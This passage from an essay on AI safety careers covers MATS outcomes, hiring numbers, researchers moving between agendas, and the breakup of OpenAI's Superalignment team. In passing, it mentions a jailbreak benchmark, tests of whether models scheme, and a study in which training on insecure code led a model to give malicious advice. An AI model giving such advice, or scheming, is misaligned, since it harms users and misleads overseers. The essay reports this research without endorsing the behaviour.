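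Even a perfect count would not show how many people MATS had helped to stay, because MATS picks people who would probably do well anyway. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, and roughly 120 received offers. It would be useful to compare participants with applicants who were narrowly rejected, as in the study of near misses at the US National Institutes of Health. MATS could attempt this because it ranks its applicants.

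MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025. According to an unsigned analysis of the survey, 32 people said better research or technical skills had helped them, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The analysis treats these results as an upper limit on the programme's effect because successful alumni were more likely to respond. It also concludes that connections and credentials mattered more than skills, which holds if one adds the last three answers together, though skills were the most common single answer. A mentor's reference may be especially valuable to someone whose last project failed, since employers can't easily judge a researcher's ability from a failed project.

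Experienced researchers have had fewer programmes to choose from. In August 2026 MATS announced a residency of 6 to 24 months for up to 30 people a year. One track is for people with a research record who want to move into AI safety, such as professors on sabbatical. Another is for people founding a new agenda or organisation, and it excludes anyone who wants to extend an existing agenda. MATS will accept confidential or unpublished work as evidence of ability, which would help people who had worked on a private programme like MIRI's. The first residents start in early 2027, so there are no results yet.

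### How many jobs there are

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and another 500 on non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Non-technical work has grown fivefold while technical work has doubled, which favours researchers willing to move into governance, although the estimates count filled posts rather than vacancies.

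The technical side gained roughly 100 jobs a year over that period. In summer 2026, MATS alone took about 120 fellows, and it started another group in September. Departures also create vacancies, and the field may have grown faster since 2025. Still, if training programmes keep expanding at this rate and hiring doesn't grow too, more people will finish them than employers can take on.

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones, which made employers extremely selective. AI tools were making this worse by doing more of the routine work that beginners used to do. Large laboratories also tended to hire internally for jobs that mainly involved implementing other people's ideas. The shortage should help people who can lead a team in a new area, such as Beth Barnes or Geoffrey Irving,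 but it makes finding work harder for a junior researcher who has spent two years on an agenda that produced nothing publishable.

Technical people can now realistically find work in government. Alexandra Souly, a software engineer at Microsoft, used a transition grant to study machine learning. She worked first on cooperation between AI systems and then on how they could learn human values, before switching to language model safety. She helped create StrongREJECT, a widely used test of jailbreaks, and later joined the UK's AI Security Institute, where she now looks for signs of misalignment in the most advanced models. David Matolcsi moved from theoretical work at ARC to the European AI Office.

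Some of the jobs are at companies that build advanced AI, and not all of those are in safety. By a rough count, about 30 of the same fellowship alumni (4.5%) worked at such companies outside the safety teams. Whether they have left the field depends on what they do there.

### What researchers take with them

Daniel Tan had worked on mechanistic interpretability, including a study of how reliably researchers can steer models. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, Tan (2024) explained that he cared about a model's goals and beliefs, while researchers in the field mostly explained small mechanisms, such as how a network stores a fact. He was interested in how a model does modular addition only if the insight carried over to higher-level reasoning, and he found that it mostly had not. He decided to learn about models' minds from experiments on their behaviour, an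 approach he called prosaic interpretability.

Tan kept his question but gave up much of his method. He had to learn to design experiments that distinguish between explanations of a model's behavior without tracing its internal calculations. He thought that teams already good at this relied on intuitions that were hard to defend and so seldom published. If he is right, a newcomer will learn the skill better by working alongside such a team than by reading papers. Two months after his essay, he co-authored a well-known paper on emergent misalignment, which showed that training a model to write insecure computer code without telling the user could make it give malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

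Tan's old knowledge was still useful too. A reader pointed out that research on how networks recall facts largely explains the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B fails to infer that B is A. Knowing the mechanism helps researchers guess which other behaviours to expect. The reader was more interested in low-level mechanisms than Tan was and planned to stay in the field, so they drew different conclusions from similar evidence.

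Marius Hobbhahn also moved from interpretability to studying model behaviour. He wrote about the inner workings of networks during a MATS fellowship in 2022–23, and now runs Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme. In a statement on the MATS website, he gives most of the credit to the people he met. He writes that founders need to know and trust each other, and that the programme let them watch one another's research before committing. His new job required him to build and run an organisation, which his papers on networks would not have taught him to do.

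Thomas Larsen moved further, from theory to policy. He worked on theory with two mentors, one of them Nate Soares, and was a member of Kwa's team at MIRI. He then founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and later joined the AI Futures Project as a researcher. Larsen says that without MATS he would have been studying infra-Bayesianism on his own because he liked mathematics, with no view of his own about which parts of alignment mattered. He took a picture of the problem into policy, but hardly any of the mathematics. These accounts suggest that researchers keep their questions and colleagues more easily than their techniques, though three people who did well can't show how often that happens.

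### The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team

A company can also dissolve a team whose research is going reasonably well. OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to align systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team produced OpenAI's work on weak-to-strong generalisation. In May 2024 both leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team.

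Leike explained on X that he left OpenAI because he had long disagreed with its leaders about the company's priorities, his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He did not claim that the methods had failed. About two weeks later he announced he was joining Anthropic to continue the same mission, with a new team that would work on weak-to-strong generalisation, on supervising systems that people can't easily check, and on automating alignment research. John Schulman, who had taken over alignment research at OpenAI, followed him in August. Schulman wrote that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and do more hands-on work, and that a lack of support was not why he was leaving.

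Others from the team moved further from their old work. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which announced that its only goal and product would be a safe superintelligent system. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed in April, published a long essay on the arrival of AGI and wrote that he had founded an investment firm focused on it. William Saunders, who had resigned in February, told a US Senate subcommittee that he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI.

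Leike did not need a transition grant, because a competitor wanted the research he was already doing. Demski's employer had decided that his research would not succeed in time, and he had to persuade any new funder otherwise. Unlike a dispute about resources, a failed agenda reduces the value of a researcher's expertise just when they have to look for work. But this comparison exaggerates the difference, because Leike was famous in his field and had led a team at one of the richest AI companies. Junior members of a dissolved team would have had less choice.

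### Missing accounts

People who leave the field have little reason to write about leaving for those still in it. They may not want to criticise former colleagues, and their new employers won't care whether they write about it. Some also had a financial reason to stay silent. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI then released most former employees from these agreements.

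Coefficient Giving profiles four recipients of transition grants, all of whom now work on risks from AI or biology. Because organisations choose which success stories to publish, these profiles show how a grant can help, but not how often one does. BlueDot asks every recipient to report at the end of the grant on what they produced and how their plans changed, and sometimes follows up later. If BlueDot published the results for all 84 grants, including those of people who went back to their old jobs, outsiders would learn more than they would from another set of profiles.

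### Moving to where the money is

Making it easier to change agendas may also make researchers more alike. An applicant for a transition grant has to convince a funder that the new work could reduce catastrophic risk, and a MATS fellow has to fit a mentor's existing agenda. EA Funds argues that many funders of new projects start with their own idea of what should exist and then look for someone to build it. The outgoing head of the Long-Term Future Fund thought full-time grantmakers rarely know any one area well enough to back a promising idea that others overlook or consider low status.

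In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, says it is putting more staff time into strategy and headhunting, at least for now. It closed an open call for proposals to free up that time, though it would have preferred to do both. It expects to direct about $1 billion in AI grants from its main partner, Good Ventures, in 2026, at least 40 times what Lightcone Commons expects to give in its first round. A researcher whose agenda has just failed now has one fewer place to send an idea that no funder is looking for.

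Concentration can also be a sign that the field is learning. Once several groups had found that linear probes beat sparse autoencoders at practical tasks, it made sense for money and people to move elsewhere. A popular area also offers a newcomer mentors, standard tests and colleagues who can spot mistakes early. A researcher who has just misjudged one agenda has some reason to give other people's judgement more weight when choosing the next.

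This reply is convincing where researchers can test competing methods on the same task, but weaker for theoretical agendas, whose popularity depends largely on a few people's forecasts of what will work and how soon powerful AI will arrive. Funders sometimes return to such work, as Coefficient Giving did with its grant to Irving's nonprofit, whose subjects include agent foundations. But Irving was already a senior researcher, and a less well-known theorist with the same idea would probably have found it much harder to raise the money.
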